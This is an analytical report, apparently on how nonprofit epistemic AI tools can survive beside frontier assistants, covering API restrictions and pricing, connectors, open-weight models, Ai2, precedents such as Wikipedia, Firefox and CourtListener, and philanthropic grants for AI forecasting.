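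Some restrictions depend on who or where the customer is. In April 2025, OpenAI began requiring some organizations to verify themselves with a government ID before using its most advanced models through the API. The ID had to be from a supported country, and each ID could verify only one organization every 90 days. In September 2025, Anthropic barred companies more than half owned by entities in unsupported regions such as China, wherever those companies operate. These rules would barely affect a university group in a supported country, but they might affect a fact-checker in exile from an unsupported one.

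### Anthropic's pause on new releases

The newest restriction applies to everyone. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed that the company had "paused the general release of new frontier models" until it could improve its misuse classifiers, which detect dangerous requests. Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that the pause has delayed some launches and that Anthropic also limited its own employees' use of one frontier model.

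In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei also announced that Anthropic would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a large collection of text. The delay therefore affects a model that doesn't exist yet and leaves Anthropic's current models available, as Rojas (2026) notes in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*.

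An outside project that already uses Claude keeps working but can't upgrade, and presumably the ordinary Claude app can't either. A pause of this kind may help a specialist tool, because *q0*, the quality that users would get without the tool, stops rising for a while. In the earlier worked example, extending the tool's lead from six months to seven lowers the cost of each added hour from $33 to $29. But this benefit would require all the leading developers to pause. If OpenAI and Google keep releasing models, ChatGPT and Gemini keep improving, and a project that can use only Claude falls behind them.

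Unequal access would harm these projects more than a general pause would. A developer could put a new model into its own assistant, or give it to chosen partners, months before selling it through the API. Johnson reports that Anthropic has given evaluators including METR and SecureBio "employee-like access" to its models, but that access is for testing the models, not for running a literature tool. Amodei favors blocking the training and deployment of new models that lack matching safeguards, so delays may become more common. If a project's whole case depends on having the strongest model in a particular month, its funder should know about that risk, even if the funder thinks the delays are good for the world.

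### The price of one systematic review

Suppose a review starts with 5,000 abstracts of 400 tokens each and ends with 200 full papers of 15,000 tokens each. The abstracts total 2 million tokens and the papers 3 million, so the model reads 5 million. If it writes 100 tokens about each abstract and 2,500 about each paper, it writes 1 million tokens in total.

The table uses list prices from December 2025, when Elicit compared the first two models. DeepSeek is a Chinese company, and the price shown is for its own API. Other companies host the same open-weight model at different prices.

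| Model | Price per million tokens read / written | Reading | Writing | Total | Total with 3 million extra tokens of reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | $5.00 / $25.00 | $25.00 | $25.00 | $50.00 | $125.00 |
| GPT-5 | $1.25 / $10.00 | $6.25 | $10.00 | $16.25 | $46.25 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 (open-weight) | $0.28 / $0.42 | $1.40 | $0.42 | $1.82 | $3.08 |

The last column accounts for the model's reasoning, which developers bill as output even when the customer never sees it. Design choices can affect the bill even more. If a tool extracts 20 facts from each paper and rereads the whole paper for each one, the model reads 62 million tokens instead of 5 million, and the Opus reading bill rises from $25 to $310. Discounts for repeated text would reduce that. These prices are a year old, so anyone budgeting a review should use current ones. For a review that reads 5 million tokens,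 the total is five times the price per million tokens read, plus the price of whatever the model writes.

These amounts are small for a paying customer. A researcher whose time costs $40 an hour recovers $50 by saving 75 minutes, and the evaluators in Elicit's own test expected to save far more time than that. Even doubling the price wouldn't change many decisions.

If 10,000 users of a free tool each ran one such review a month on Opus, the model fees would be $6 million a year, twice the budget in the earlier worked example. On DeepSeek, they would be about $218,000. So a nonprofit that wants to offer systematic reviews for free has to use cheaper models, ration use or find a sponsor. A frontier developer pays only its own computing costs for the same work, and can recover them from people who subscribe for other reasons.

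### Why an upgrade helps the rival too

Renting models has large benefits. When a developer releases a better model, a company can use it in its tool without paying to train it, and the company can also change suppliers. Elicit published its comparison of Opus 4.5 with three other models about three weeks after Opus 4.5 came out. A company with a good set of test questions can repeat the comparison for every important release. Running the models costs little, since most of the expense is in having people work out the right answers, which can be reused in the next comparison.

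A new model improves the developer's own assistant as well as the specialist's tool. Suppose a model alone scores 80 on some test of literature work, the developer's research feature adds 5 points, and a specialist's scaffold adds 10. The specialist leads by 90 to 85. Now a new model scores 86 alone. If the features still add as much as before, both products gain 6 points and the lead is still 5. But if the new model can also do half of what the scaffold did, the scaffold adds only 5 points, and the two products tie at 91. The specialist's users are better off than before, and its product scores higher on its own tests, but its counterfactual impact has fallen to zero. Something like this may have happened in AstaBench, where GPT-5 helped simple agents and slightly hurt most of Ai2's specialized ones.

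Specialist tools have some advantage because they can choose among developers' models. ChatGPT runs on OpenAI's models even in months when Anthropic's are better at reading tables. Someone whose university provides only Gemini can use Claude through a specialist tool without knowing which model is best. But people can also buy a second subscription, so this helps most with users who wouldn't bother to.

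### Working inside Claude and ChatGPT

Anthropic created the Model Context Protocol in late 2024, and OpenAI and Google now support it. *What If Claude or ChatGPT Could Search Academic Databases For You* (Tay, 2026) explains that the protocol lets a data provider build one server that any compatible assistant can use. In one of Tay's examples, Claude searches Consensus for papers, takes the top three, and looks up in Scite how many later studies supported or disputed each.

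Elicit offers its search, reports and entire systematic review process through a connector and an API, on its Pro plan and above. One customer, a healthcare communications agency, replaced the link it had built to the medical database PubMed with Elicit, and found that Elicit had broader coverage and more useful results. This account comes from Elicit, but it is helpful because it shows what the agency used before. For this customer, Elicit added only the improvement over the PubMed link.

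Free Law Project's *MCP* describes a similar server for CourtListener, the nonprofit's database of American court records. The server works with both Claude and ChatGPT. A connector suits this kind of nonprofit well because legal answers based on real cases are useful wherever people read them.

A connector divides the relationship with the user between the service and the assistant's developer. With Scite, people sign in at Scite's own site to authorize the link, and when the connector launched in February 2026, only paying Scite subscribers could use it, according to Library Learning Space (2026). Scite therefore keeps the account and the subscription. The assistant's developer keeps the conversation, and its model normally determines when to call Scite, what query to send and how to present the results. Scite receives the query but doesn't see which papers the user goes on to read or what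 they conclude, which it could partly observe on its own site. Someone who uses a free service only through Claude also never sees its appeal for donations.

The data may belong to someone other than the project or the frontier developer. A license to show a passage on a website doesn't necessarily allow a company to pass it to another company's AI. At launch, Scite's connector covered only open-access articles, and Scite was still talking to publishers about the rest.

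Connectors also make suppliers easier to replace. Tay notes that Scite and Consensus search broadly similar open indexes, so an assistant could use either for an ordinary question. Unlike Consensus, Scite can find papers that many later studies dispute, and a function like that gives an assistant a reason to choose it. Suppliers also set limits on use. Consensus allowed 1,000 searches a month through its connector, which Tay thought ordinary users would rarely reach but systematic reviewers might. He also warned that the arrangement was experimental and that companies might withdraw features as their business models changed.

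One advantage of connectors is that they make *q0* unusually easy to measure, because a project can give the same assistant the same questions with the connector on and off. The Spanish plume study made a similar comparison with a library login. Elicit, Scite and Free Law Project could each publish the results of this comparison, which would be better evidence of what they add than their user counts.

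### Open-weight models as a way out

Once a project has downloaded a model, nobody can raise the model's price or switch it off. The project still has to pay for computing, but it can choose among hosts and finish a review on the same model it started with. This is an advantage over any API for work that people need to repeat years later.

The usual objection is that open-weight models lag behind closed ones, though estimates of the gap depend on what counts as open. Nathan Lambert, who worked on Ai2's Olmo models, put the gap between open and closed systems at about 18 months in early 2025, according to The Decoder. Olmo is fully open, meaning that Ai2 publishes its training data and code as well as the finished model. Lambert wrote *Farewell Ai2*, published in Interconnects, when he left in mid-2026. In it he judged that fully open recipes for post-training, the later stage that makes a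 raw model useful, were as far behind as ever and "falling further behind". The best models with only their weights released are closer, probably some months behind.

Whether it matters that a model is a few months behind depends on the task. Elicit could already extract simple facts from papers with few errors in early 2025, so an older model is often good enough for that kind of work. The delay matters more in forecasting, where a forecaster running on a model six months behind would lose at least half of the lead that a good scaffold gives it.

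Most of the strongest open-weight models come from Chinese companies. Even Ai2 built the first version of DR Tulu, its open research agent, on a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. A downloaded copy sends nothing to China and keeps working if relations get worse. But Alibaba or DeepSeek could stop publishing new weights, and a fallback that is never updated is useful for only a year or two. Government customers may also refuse Chinese models regardless of the technical facts. Slant is another concern for an epistemic tool. It matters little when the model extracts doses from a paper it has been given, but much more when a user asks about Taiwan. A project should test for slant, and can do so easily because it controls the model.

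### Whether a nonprofit can keep training its own

Ai2 is the obvious candidate to supply an independent alternative. It has about 200 staff, and its literature products already compete with the general assistants. In November 2025 it released Olmo 3, whose largest version has 32 billion parameters. According to Interconnects' *Olmo 3*, Ai2 aimed to compete on performance rather than just reproduce models from 6 to 12 months earlier.

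In March 2026 Ai2's chief executive, Ali Farhadi, stepped down. The board's chair, Bill Hilf, told GeekWire that Farhadi wanted to work on AI at the largest scale, that the cost of doing so openly was "extraordinary", and that the board had to consider whether it was the best use of philanthropic money. GeekWire's *Microsoft adds more former Ai2 researchers to its superintelligence team* reports that by May at least ten former Ai2 staff had joined Microsoft, including Farhadi and the core of the Olmo team. It also reports that Ai2's main funder, a $3.1 billion foundation set up under Paul Allen's instructions, had stopped giving Ai2 an annual budget and now considered individual proposals instead.

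Ai2 still plans to develop Olmo. Also in May, it switched on a new computing cluster, part of a five-year, $152 million program funded by the US National Science Foundation and the chipmaker Nvidia. In Ai2's *Open by design* (2026), Iz Beltagy, who had returned to lead Olmo research, listed "scaled pretraining" among the team's plans. Lambert's account is gloomier. He never got another big post-training project going after Olmo 3, and he described Ai2 as facing a "rebuild", though one with plenty of resources.

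Ai2 can probably afford more models the size of Olmo 3, but Hilf seems right about the far larger models he was discussing. An online summary of the technical report *Olmo 3* estimates that training took 56 days on 1,024 Nvidia chips and cost $2.75 million, or about $2 per chip per hour. That excludes failed and exploratory runs, which Ai2 estimates take up 82 percent of a training effort in some cases. If that was true of Olmo 3, the computing for the whole effort cost about $15 million. The new program is worth about $30 million a year, though it also has to pay for other research.

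Ai2's latest pretrained models are smaller. Olmicro, released on 30 November 2026, is a set of five models with 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters, meant for studying how models learn. They are valuable for research but unsuitable for running a literature assistant. Ai2 also depends partly on large companies. Nvidia provides $77 million of the $152 million, and Google is giving Ai2 about $5 million plus cloud credits to develop a climate model, as Bishop (2026) reports in *Ai2 gets $5M from Google*.

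Most outside projects could more cheaply train a small open-weight model for one job. Ai2's *Introducing DR Tulu 2*, published on 1 December 2026, describes a research agent with 4 billion parameters. Training such an agent can take around 10 million searches. Ai2 had previously bought these from commercial services, whose fees and rate limits held up the work more than the computing did. This time it collected the web pages in advance and had the agent search the local copy during training. In Ai2's experiments, search fees fell from $4,548 to $17.52, and the average wait for results fell from 186 seconds to 0.8 seconds.

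DR Tulu 2 beat the strongest earlier open agent, Alibaba's Tongyi DeepResearch, by an average of 9.7 points across ten benchmarks, and Ai2 saw no loss of performance when the agent moved to the live web. These are Ai2's own tests, and the main comparisons are with other open agents, so they don't show that DR Tulu 2 can replace ChatGPT's deep research. But as few as 100 practice questions improved an agent at a new kind of research task, and a small team that knows its field could produce that many. Lambert also expects medium-sized models trained for particular tasks to easily beat frontier models on price. A project that takes this route can own its agent outright, but it will need someone to keep publishing the models it starts from.

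## Nonprofit and open projects that lasted beside dominant commercial products

Nonprofits competed with much richer companies long before general AI assistants existed. Wikipedia, Firefox, OpenStreetMap, Let's Encrypt and CourtListener have each lasted at least ten years beside a dominant commercial product. They show how a small organization can survive, though five successes are not enough to estimate the odds of survival.

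### The five survivors

Wikipedia began in 2001 as a rival to paid encyclopedias such as Britannica and Encarta, which Microsoft closed in 2009. It now competes for readers with search engines and chatbots that use its articles. Most of its money comes from small donations. Anyone may copy the text for free, but the community of volunteers who keep it up to date is hard to copy. People view its 65 million articles nearly 15 billion times a month (Çıtak, 2026, *Wikimedia Foundation secures AI data deals with Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and more*).

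The Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that runs Wikipedia, reported in October 2025 that human page views had fallen by about 8 percent in a year. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) measured one cause of the decline. Google made AI Overviews, the AI-written answers above its search results, standard in the US in May 2024, but not in the European Union until 2025. The study therefore compared search visits to about 500,000 English articles with search visits to the same articles in German.

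Average monthly search visits per article fell 15.7 percent on English Wikipedia, from 4,222 to 3,559, and 10.8 percent on German Wikipedia, from 624 to 557. English traffic therefore ended up about 5.5 percent lower than if it had followed the German trend, and 4.8 percent lower than if it had followed the French trend. The loss is roughly 100 million visits a month. About 40 percent of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the US, so if American readers account for the whole loss, their search visits fell by 12 to 14 percent. *What Wikipedia Reveals About AI Overviews And Web Traffic* (Southern, 2026) reports that Google disputes this way of measuring referrals. The data also stop in December 2024, before many people had switched to chatbots for this kind of question.

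Some companies that use Wikipedia's articles now pay for faster and larger transfers than scraping allows. Wikimedia Enterprise's *Wikipedia 25th Anniversary Enterprise Partners Announcement* (2026) named Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and Perplexity as partners, alongside Google. *Wikimedia Foundation strikes deals with Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, and Perplexity* notes that nobody disclosed the terms. In the year to June 2024, before most of these announcements, Wikimedia Enterprise brought in about $3.4 million of the foundation's $185 million in revenue. If the rest of the revenue fell by 5 percent along with visits, the foundation would lose about $9 million. The foundation has some bargaining power because it slows down certain scrapers, as *Wikipedia is battling for the soul of the internet* (2026) reports.

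Firefox has survived with a much smaller share of users than it once had. The nonprofit Mozilla launched it in 2004 to compete with Microsoft's Internet Explorer. According to StatCounter, its share of web use fell from about 32 percent in late 2009 to a little over 2 percent in late 2025, during years of competition from Google's Chrome. A newcomer would struggle to copy Firefox's browser engine, Gecko, which turns a page's code into what the reader sees. Gecko is the only major browser engine that neither Google nor Apple leads.

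Most of Mozilla's money comes from Firefox's main rival, Google, which pays to be the browser's default search engine. Mozilla's finance chief, Eric Muhlheim, testified in May 2025 that Firefox brought in about 90 percent of Mozilla's revenue and that about 85 percent of that came from Google, which works out to roughly three quarters of Mozilla's total revenue. Muhlheim warned that losing the deal could put Firefox out of business, but that September the judge in Google's antitrust case let such payments continue.

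OpenStreetMap began in Britain in 2004, when official map data was expensive, and its main rival is now Google Maps. Volunteers have made its map by surveying on foot, tracing and correcting errors. More than 10 million people have registered, though far fewer edit in any given month. Its foundation has run on hundreds of thousands of pounds a year, from donations and from corporate members such as Microsoft and the map company TomTom. Most people see its data inside companies' products. In 2018, Google raised the price of 1,000 basic map loads from 50 cents to $7, which led some developers to switch to OpenStreetMap.

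Let's Encrypt supplies the digital certificates that websites need for secure connections. Commercial issuers used to charge for most of these, and site owners often installed them by hand. Let's Encrypt opened to the public in December 2015 and issues them free and automatically, with money from sponsors including Google, Mozilla, Amazon and Cisco. Its planned budget for 2019 was $3.6 million, less than 4 cents for each of the more than 100 million websites it served that year. By late 2025 it often issued 10 million certificates a day. The trust it has from browser makers is hard to copy because a new issuer needs years of audits to earn it.

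Of the projects that lasted, CourtListener is the most like an epistemic AI project. It belongs to the Free Law Project, which had four employees in 2024. It competes with Westlaw, LexisNexis and PACER, the US courts' paid website. PACER charges 10 cents a page and will charge 12 cents from January 2027, according to Free Law Project's *FLP Insider* (2026).

Free Law Project's best asset is a public archive of court documents that grows as people use PACER, the US federal courts' paid records system. When a lawyer or journalist who has installed the RECAP browser extension buys a document, the extension sends a copy to the archive, and other RECAP users can then get it free. The legal journalist Chris Geidner describes using the extension for every filing he buys in *Why Law Dork's Chris Geidner Supports Free Law Project* (2026). The archive now has more than 250 million pages. Buying 250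 million pages at 10 cents each would cost $25 million, but the real bill would be lower because PACER caps the charge for most documents.

Other parts of the collection take manual work. About 200 programs collect decisions from court websites, but most courts' decisions get official page numbers only when a publisher prints them. The Free Law Project therefore buys and scans the books. Palin (2026), in *Free Law Project Is Scanning America's Case Law*, reported more than 200,000 scanned pages in April and a goal of 2.5 million by the fall. The project also has to remove the publishers' editorial notes, because publishers sometimes claim copyright in them. In November it added Supreme Court filings back to 2000. Users can't search the text of these filings on the court's own website, according to Reitman (2026), in *RECAP Grows*.

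Siviq's *Free Law Project* reproduces the organization's 2024 tax filing, which shows revenue of $1.35 million. Service fees supplied 77 percent of that, up from 49 percent of a smaller total the year before. Expenses were just under $1 million, half of them for information technology. Free Law Project's *Our 2025 Director's Letter* (2025) reports more than 2 million monthly visitors. On a late 2026 donation page, the Free Law Project claims more than 10 million without explaining the increase, and some of the extra visitors may be automated programs.

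CourtListener still lacks a citator, a tool lawyers need to check whether a case is still good law. In its 2025 letter, the project planned to finish a free one in 2026 with help from more than 80 volunteers, but it was still building it in May. Thomson Reuters has had one for decades. LawSites' *Two Legal Research Providers Launch MCP Integrations with Claude* (2026) reports the company's figure of 1.4 billion signals about whether cases remain valid. Many lawyers will therefore keep paying for Thomson Reuters' Westlaw or a competitor.

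### What kept them going

People who admire these projects usually credit one of five mechanisms. Here is how each applies to the five projects.

| Mechanism | Wikipedia | Firefox | OpenStreetMap | Let's Encrypt | CourtListener |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteers supply the data | Yes | No | Yes | No | Partly |
| Rivals need the same standard | No | Partly | Partly | Yes | No |
| Rivals supply revenue | A little | Most of it | Some | Some | Probably some |
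| No owner to enrich | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Very low running costs | For its size | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Volunteers built Wikipedia and OpenStreetMap, but a large rival makes it harder to recruit new ones. Nagaraj and Piezunka (2024), in *The Divergent Effect of Competition on Platforms*, studied contributions to OpenStreetMap as Google Maps reached different countries at different times. After Google Maps arrived, new members contributed less to OpenStreetMap and existing members contributed more. Such a community can look healthy for years while it runs short of new members.

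Wikipedia could have the same problem, since someone who reads its facts in a chatbot never sees the edit button. AI also gives existing editors more work, because they now have to check machine-written text that may contain errors, according to InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект загрожує Вікіпедії* (2026), which summarizes a Guardian article. Co-founder Jimmy Wales said in June that Wikipedia doesn't trust AI enough to let it edit articles directly, and he called AI's invented facts "very, very bad" (Kitson, 2026, *Wikipedia won't let AI edit articles, co-founder says*).

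Of these projects, Let's Encrypt has benefited most from a shared standard. Websites request and renew its certificates through ACME, a protocol that Let's Encrypt's founders helped design and that became an official internet standard in 2019. Google and several commercial issuers now also offer certificates through ACME, so a website can leave Let's Encrypt by changing a few settings. The standard therefore protects free automatic encryption better than it protects the organization. Shared standards have helped Firefox less. Mozilla helps write the web's standards, but many developers test their pages mainly in Chrome because most of their visitors use it. In mapping, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and TomTom formed a group in 2022 to pool open map data, much of it from OpenStreetMap.

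Rivals fund these projects more often than the usual story about donations suggests. Google has paid three of the five and got something it needed from each: searches from Firefox, a more secure web from Let's Encrypt, and facts from Wikipedia. CourtListener also supplies data to other legal publishers, including HeinOnline, which used it to launch a case law service, according to Free Law Project's *Volunteers Needed*. Free Law Project also lists OpenAI among the organizations it works with. Money from rivals seems fairly reliable while they still need what they are buying, but Google's cuts to fact-checking charities show how quickly it can end when the company cares less.

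None of the five projects has an owner who profits from it, which probably helps with recruiting and trust. But this isn't strictly necessary, because people also mapped roads for Google without pay through its Map Maker program until Google closed it in 2017. It also isn't enough, since several projects without such an owner failed.

Low costs let an organization survive a bad year. OpenStreetMap uses volunteers and Let's Encrypt uses automation to do work that would otherwise require paid staff. Firefox, by contrast, needs hundreds of programmers just to keep up with other browsers, so Mozilla has long depended on Google for money.

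### The ones that closed

Mozilla closed two other products in July 2025. Fakespot, which it had bought in 2023, used AI to judge whether online product reviews were genuine, so it was an epistemic tool. Pocket, bought in 2017, let people save articles to read later. Mozilla said it couldn't find a sustainable model for Fakespot and that the way people save and read had changed since Pocket began.

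Firefox survived because Google was willing to pay for the searches it sent. Its parent, mission and public trust can't explain its survival, since Fakespot and Pocket had the same parent and mission and some of the same trust. No rich company needed Fakespot to exist, and Amazon, whose reviews Fakespot judged, began writing its own AI summaries of reviews in 2023. Pocket's users could save a link in any browser, and one person's saved list did little to improve the product for others.

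Jimmy Wales launched Wikia Search in January 2008 as an open alternative to Google, with public code and volunteers who rated and edited the results. It never gained many users, reportedly drawing about 10,000 a month before it closed in March 2009. It shared Wikipedia's founder, appeal to volunteers and faith in openness, but it was harder to make useful while small. People can use an encyclopedia with only 5,000 articles if it has the one they want, but they will return to Google if a new search engine misses most of the web.

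Benjamin Mako Hill's *Almost Wikipedia* (2013) makes a more careful comparison, between Wikipedia and seven other early attempts at an online encyclopedia. Hill concluded that Wikipedia attracted more contributors because people already understood what an encyclopedia was, its founders concentrated on articles instead of software, editing was easy, and nobody owned a page. One of the seven was Nupedia, Wales's earlier project, which put articles through a long expert review and finished only about two dozen. This is better evidence than a list of successful projects, but eight cases are too few to show which feature mattered most.

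ROSS Intelligence, a commercial legal research startup with an early AI product, shut down in 2021 under a copyright lawsuit from Thomson Reuters. It is now trying to return, and the legal software company Clio has sued to avoid having to resume supplying it with case law, according to Ambrogi (2026), in *As ROSS Seeks to Come Back from the Dead, Clio Sues*. Five years after closing, ROSS still needs another company's database, while CourtListener has its own copy of the cases, though its product has been plainer for most of its life.

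The projects that survived were all useful to their first users, and somebody with time or money had a reason to keep them going. Wikia Search wasn't useful to its first users, and nobody with time or money had enough reason to keep Fakespot and Pocket going. A good product was therefore necessary but not enough. This explanation comes from looking back at about ten cases, so it deserves less confidence than a prediction that had come true.

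### When the platform's owner enters the market

Google owns Android and sometimes releases an app that competes with those of outside developers. This is a closer parallel to an AI developer adding a feature that its customers already sell, and two studies of Android apps have examined it.

Foerderer, Kude and colleagues (2018), in *Does Platform Owner's Entry Crowd Out Innovation?*, studied the launch of Google Photos in 2015. They followed 6,620 apps and compared photography apps with similar apps in categories that Google hadn't entered. After the launch, photography apps became 9.6 percent more likely to release a major update. They attribute this mostly to the attention Google's launch drew to photography apps, which gave developers more customers and feedback. Larger developers with a wider range of products gained the most.

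Wen and Zhu (2019), in *Threat of Platform-Owner Entry and Complementor Responses*, studied how app developers reacted when Google seemed likely to enter their market and after it had entered. They compared apps that did the same job as Google's with apps that didn't. As the threat grew, developers updated the affected apps less often and raised their prices. After Google entered, developers cut updates and raised prices further. They kept innovating, but moved that effort to new apps and to apps that Google's entry didn't affect. Wen and Zhu suggest that this may have reduced waste, because many apps already offered similar features.

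The results probably differ mainly because Google's products matched competing apps to different degrees. Photography is a broad category, and someone who stores pictures in Google Photos may still want another app to add filters or make collages. A free flashlight built into the phone leaves very little reason to install another one. Timing also matters, because Foerderer and colleagues measured the response to one famous launch, while Wen and Zhu also captured the period beforehand, when developers expected competition but had not yet gained extra attention from customers.

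Neither result applies directly to a nonprofit. An update doesn't necessarily benefit users. A company can sensibly raise prices to earn what it can from an app with a limited future, but a free literature tool can't. A project that makes only one tool would also find it hard to move its staff to another product, or to share in the gains that went mainly to large developers.

Still, the distinction between a close substitute and a neighboring product is useful for AI tools. When OpenAI and Google launched deep research, they probably made more people aware that AI could review papers, and may have sent some of them to Elicit or Undermind. That attention would help a project that does something deep research doesn't, such as searching licensed full texts. A project that only produces cited reports would get the same attention, but its new users would have no reason to stay.

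### How much carries over to AI tools

A scaffold resembles Firefox more than Wikipedia because it is software that has to keep up with a richer rival's constant improvements. Firefox lost most of its market share even though it had hundreds of millions of dollars a year to spend. It has survived because Google found it worthwhile to provide three quarters of its budget, and a literature assistant can hardly count on similar funding from OpenAI.

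Cheap software helps both nonprofits and their commercial competitors. In 2025 the Free Law Project used AI to transcribe more than three million minutes of court audio, which made the recordings searchable by their words for the first time. Few organizations of its size could have paid people to type that much. But a competitor could transcribe the same public recordings just as cheaply. Digitizing the printed books would be harder, because somebody still has to buy, open and scan them.

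Google could easily afford to copy even the Free Law Project's archive of court filings. Buying the collection would cost up to $25 million, about 25 times what the project spent in 2024, so another nonprofit would struggle to do it. Google has little reason to buy it while the data is available for free or for a modest fee, which limits how much the Free Law Project can charge. The same applies to any dataset that an outside project hopes to sell to frontier developers.

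The hardest thing to repeat may be the years these projects had to grow. English Wikipedia took about five years to reach a million articles, and during that time most readers' alternatives were books, CD-ROMs and scattered websites. A volunteer project starting today would have to attract its first contributors while AI assistants already give passable answers and improve every few months. The OpenStreetMap study suggests that a strong rival puts off new contributors in particular. Existing communities are therefore in a better position than new ones that copy their methods.

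Fees are also a more reliable source of income than donation appeals when people reach a service through an AI assistant. The Free Law Project already earns most of its revenue from fees. *AI Tools and Assistants such as Claude Can Now Connect* (O'Diah, 2026) offers commercial customers bulk data and licenses beyond the free connector. Fee income can grow as AI products need more court data, whether or not anyone visits CourtListener.

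Survival is also a poor measure of what a project adds. If Let's Encrypt closed next year, the transition would be painful, but most websites could get free certificates elsewhere through the protocol it helped create. Its continuing counterfactual impact may therefore be smaller than its 10 million daily certificates suggest, largely because it changed what other providers offer. Cloudflare had already begun giving free certificates to its own customers in 2014, so some of that change was coming anyway. Wikipedia would be harder to replace, because companies can quickly copy every article but would then need to find people to keep correcting the copy.

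## What philanthropic money for epistemic AI has produced so far

Most grants for epistemic AI date from 2024 or later, so it is too early to know whether they paid for anything that will last as long as Wikipedia or Firefox. The best-documented funder is Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), which gives partly to reduce the risk of global catastrophes. It publishes the purpose and amount of most of its grants, but seldom their results.

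### The grants on record

Ought, the nonprofit where Elicit began, was an early recipient. It received $525,000 in May 2018, $1 million in November 2019 and $1,593,333 in January 2020, according to Open Philanthropy's *Ought — General Support (2020)*. Good Ventures, a foundation that funds many of Open Philanthropy's grants, lists the January 2020 grant as $1,333,333. Another donor may have covered the difference, or one of the figures may be wrong.

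Open Philanthropy made its first grant to Ought because it considered the research area important and neglected, saw signs that Ought was well run, and trusted the judgment of its technical adviser Paul Christiano, who was also funding Ought. It planned to call Ought once a year to ask about hiring, research, testing and whether other researchers were building on the work. It didn't plan to ask about users, which made sense for a research group without a product. The descriptions of the two later grants don't include Ought's answers.

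Most of the later money went to forecasting. The table's last column is a judgment based on the type of work, because nobody has tested each project against a general assistant.

| Awarded | Recipient and purpose | Amount | Status in 2026 | Does a general assistant do the same? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018–2020 | Ought, general support | $3.12 million | Elicit is still running | Partly |
| March 2024 | FutureSearch, a forecasting benchmark | $606,600 | The company still compares models as forecasters | No |
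| No date given | Metaculus, tournaments between AI and people | $532,400 | Tournaments continued into the summer | No |
| No date given | Forecasting Research Institute, a forecasting benchmark | $100,000 | ForecastBench published scores in August | No |
| No date given | Forecasting Research Institute, a panel of AI experts | $1.07 million | Panel active | No |
| No date given | Sage, forecasting software | $550,000 | Unknown | Partly |
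| February 2025 | Forecasting Research Institute, research on forecasting | $10.08 million | Three-year grants, still running | No |
| May 2025 | FutureSearch, automatic question writing | $356,000 | Unknown | Partly |

These grants total $16.4 million. The institute received more than two thirds, mainly through the two grants that Open Philanthropy recommended in February 2025. Ought and Sage, the two recipients that made tools for individual users, received less than a quarter. The total excludes the institute's first support, from December 2022. The list covers well-known recipients, so it probably leaves out some grants that produced nothing.

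Three of the grants came from one call for tests of how well AI agents handle important real-world tasks. They are described in Good Ventures' *FutureSearch* and Open Philanthropy's *Metaculus — Forecasting Tournaments* and *Forecasting Research Institute — Forecasting Benchmark*. The Forecasting Research Institute's grant, for work with Jacob Steinhardt's research group, was the smallest in the table. It may have had the most visible result, since it presumably helped pay for ForecastBench, although the institute also had other money.

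The Forecasting Research Institute's panel asks AI experts to forecast the technology's progress and effects (Open Philanthropy, *Forecasting Research Institute — AI Progress Forecasting Panel*). A general assistant can make such forecasts itself, but it can't supply a record of what the experts expected. FutureSearch's second grant paid for work on a shortage of good forecasting questions, and the company was to publish the results for free (Longterm Wiki, *FutureSearch — Forecasting Question Automation*). Sage used its grant for tools including Fatebook, where people record predictions (Open Philanthropy, *Sage — Software Tools for Forecasting*).

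### The 2026 call that shrank

Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* was a more direct attempt to fund epistemic AI, offering $8–10 million for AI forecasters, fact-checkers and tests of qualities such as truthfulness. Grants would typically be $100,000 to $1 million over six months to two years. Applications closed on 6 February 2026. On 25 February, Coefficient Giving announced that it was winding down its Forecasting Fund and expected to support fewer projects than planned. The fund ended on 30 March, though Coefficient Giving still makes important forecasting grants through other funds. It did not give a reason or name the winners in either notice.

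The call asked applicants how their approach differed from current practice and why it would have an advantage. This is a good way to assess *q0*, but only at the time of the application. Coefficient Giving itself thought that frontier models might forecast as well as superforecasters before 2030, even without special tuning. AI systems had probably matched superforecasters on ForecastBench by July 2026, five months after the application deadline. A project with a two-year grant to build a more accurate forecaster would still have had most of its work to do.

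Larger sums have gone to nonprofits for other uses of AI. OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) announced $50 million for 163 American organizations in October, an average of about $307,000 each. Some work in local journalism, which can supply facts for AI tools to use, but the program isn't meant to build epistemic tools.

### Small grants and a fellowship

In 2025 the Future of Life Foundation's *FLF Fellowship on AI for Human Reasoning* offered people $25,000 to $50,000 to start projects over 12 weeks, from 14 July to 3 October. It also offered advice and a shared office in the San Francisco Bay Area. The foundation wanted to bring talented researchers and builders into work on AI for reasoning and coordination, which it thought could be decisive in preventing an existential catastrophe.

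The fellowship's projects would be a good sample for studying how many such projects last, because fellows had months to turn an idea into something useful. The available follow-up is a reply to a reader of Forethought's newsletter, in which someone involved in the program wrote that several of the 2025 projects were continuing, in several cases with the foundation's support, and that further fellowships were uncertain. The reply doesn't include the share of projects that continued or any user figures.

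Another program, with a different motive, funds open-source AI projects that promote truth-seeking. FIRE, an American free-speech group, and the Cosmos Institute announced $1 million for it in May 2025 (FIRE, 2025). They chose 27 builders from hundreds of applications, according to Cosmos Institute's *Introducing the First Cohort of AI x Truth-Seeking Grant Winners*, and later added 24 more. Cosmos Institute's *AI x Truth-Seeking Grant Winners* lists the second group's grants at $1,000 to $10,000 each, so that round cost at most $240,000 before overheads.

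Cosmos Institute's *Announcing 80 new Cosmos grantees* lists a few successes from its wider grant program. One grantee, Paul de Font-Reaulx, was inspired by his grant work to co-found Sophron Research, a nonprofit that evaluates AI. The small grant may well have helped, but a list of successes leaves out grantees who stopped and applicants who built something without the money.

### Nine prototypes from one day

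In early 2025 Manifund, a site where donors fund charitable projects, and Elicit held a hackathon where about 40 people had eight hours to build software. The judges divided $10,000 among three of the nine projects. Manifund's *AI for Epistemics Hackathon* describes all nine, including the six that won nothing, so they make a more complete sample than a funder's list of successes.

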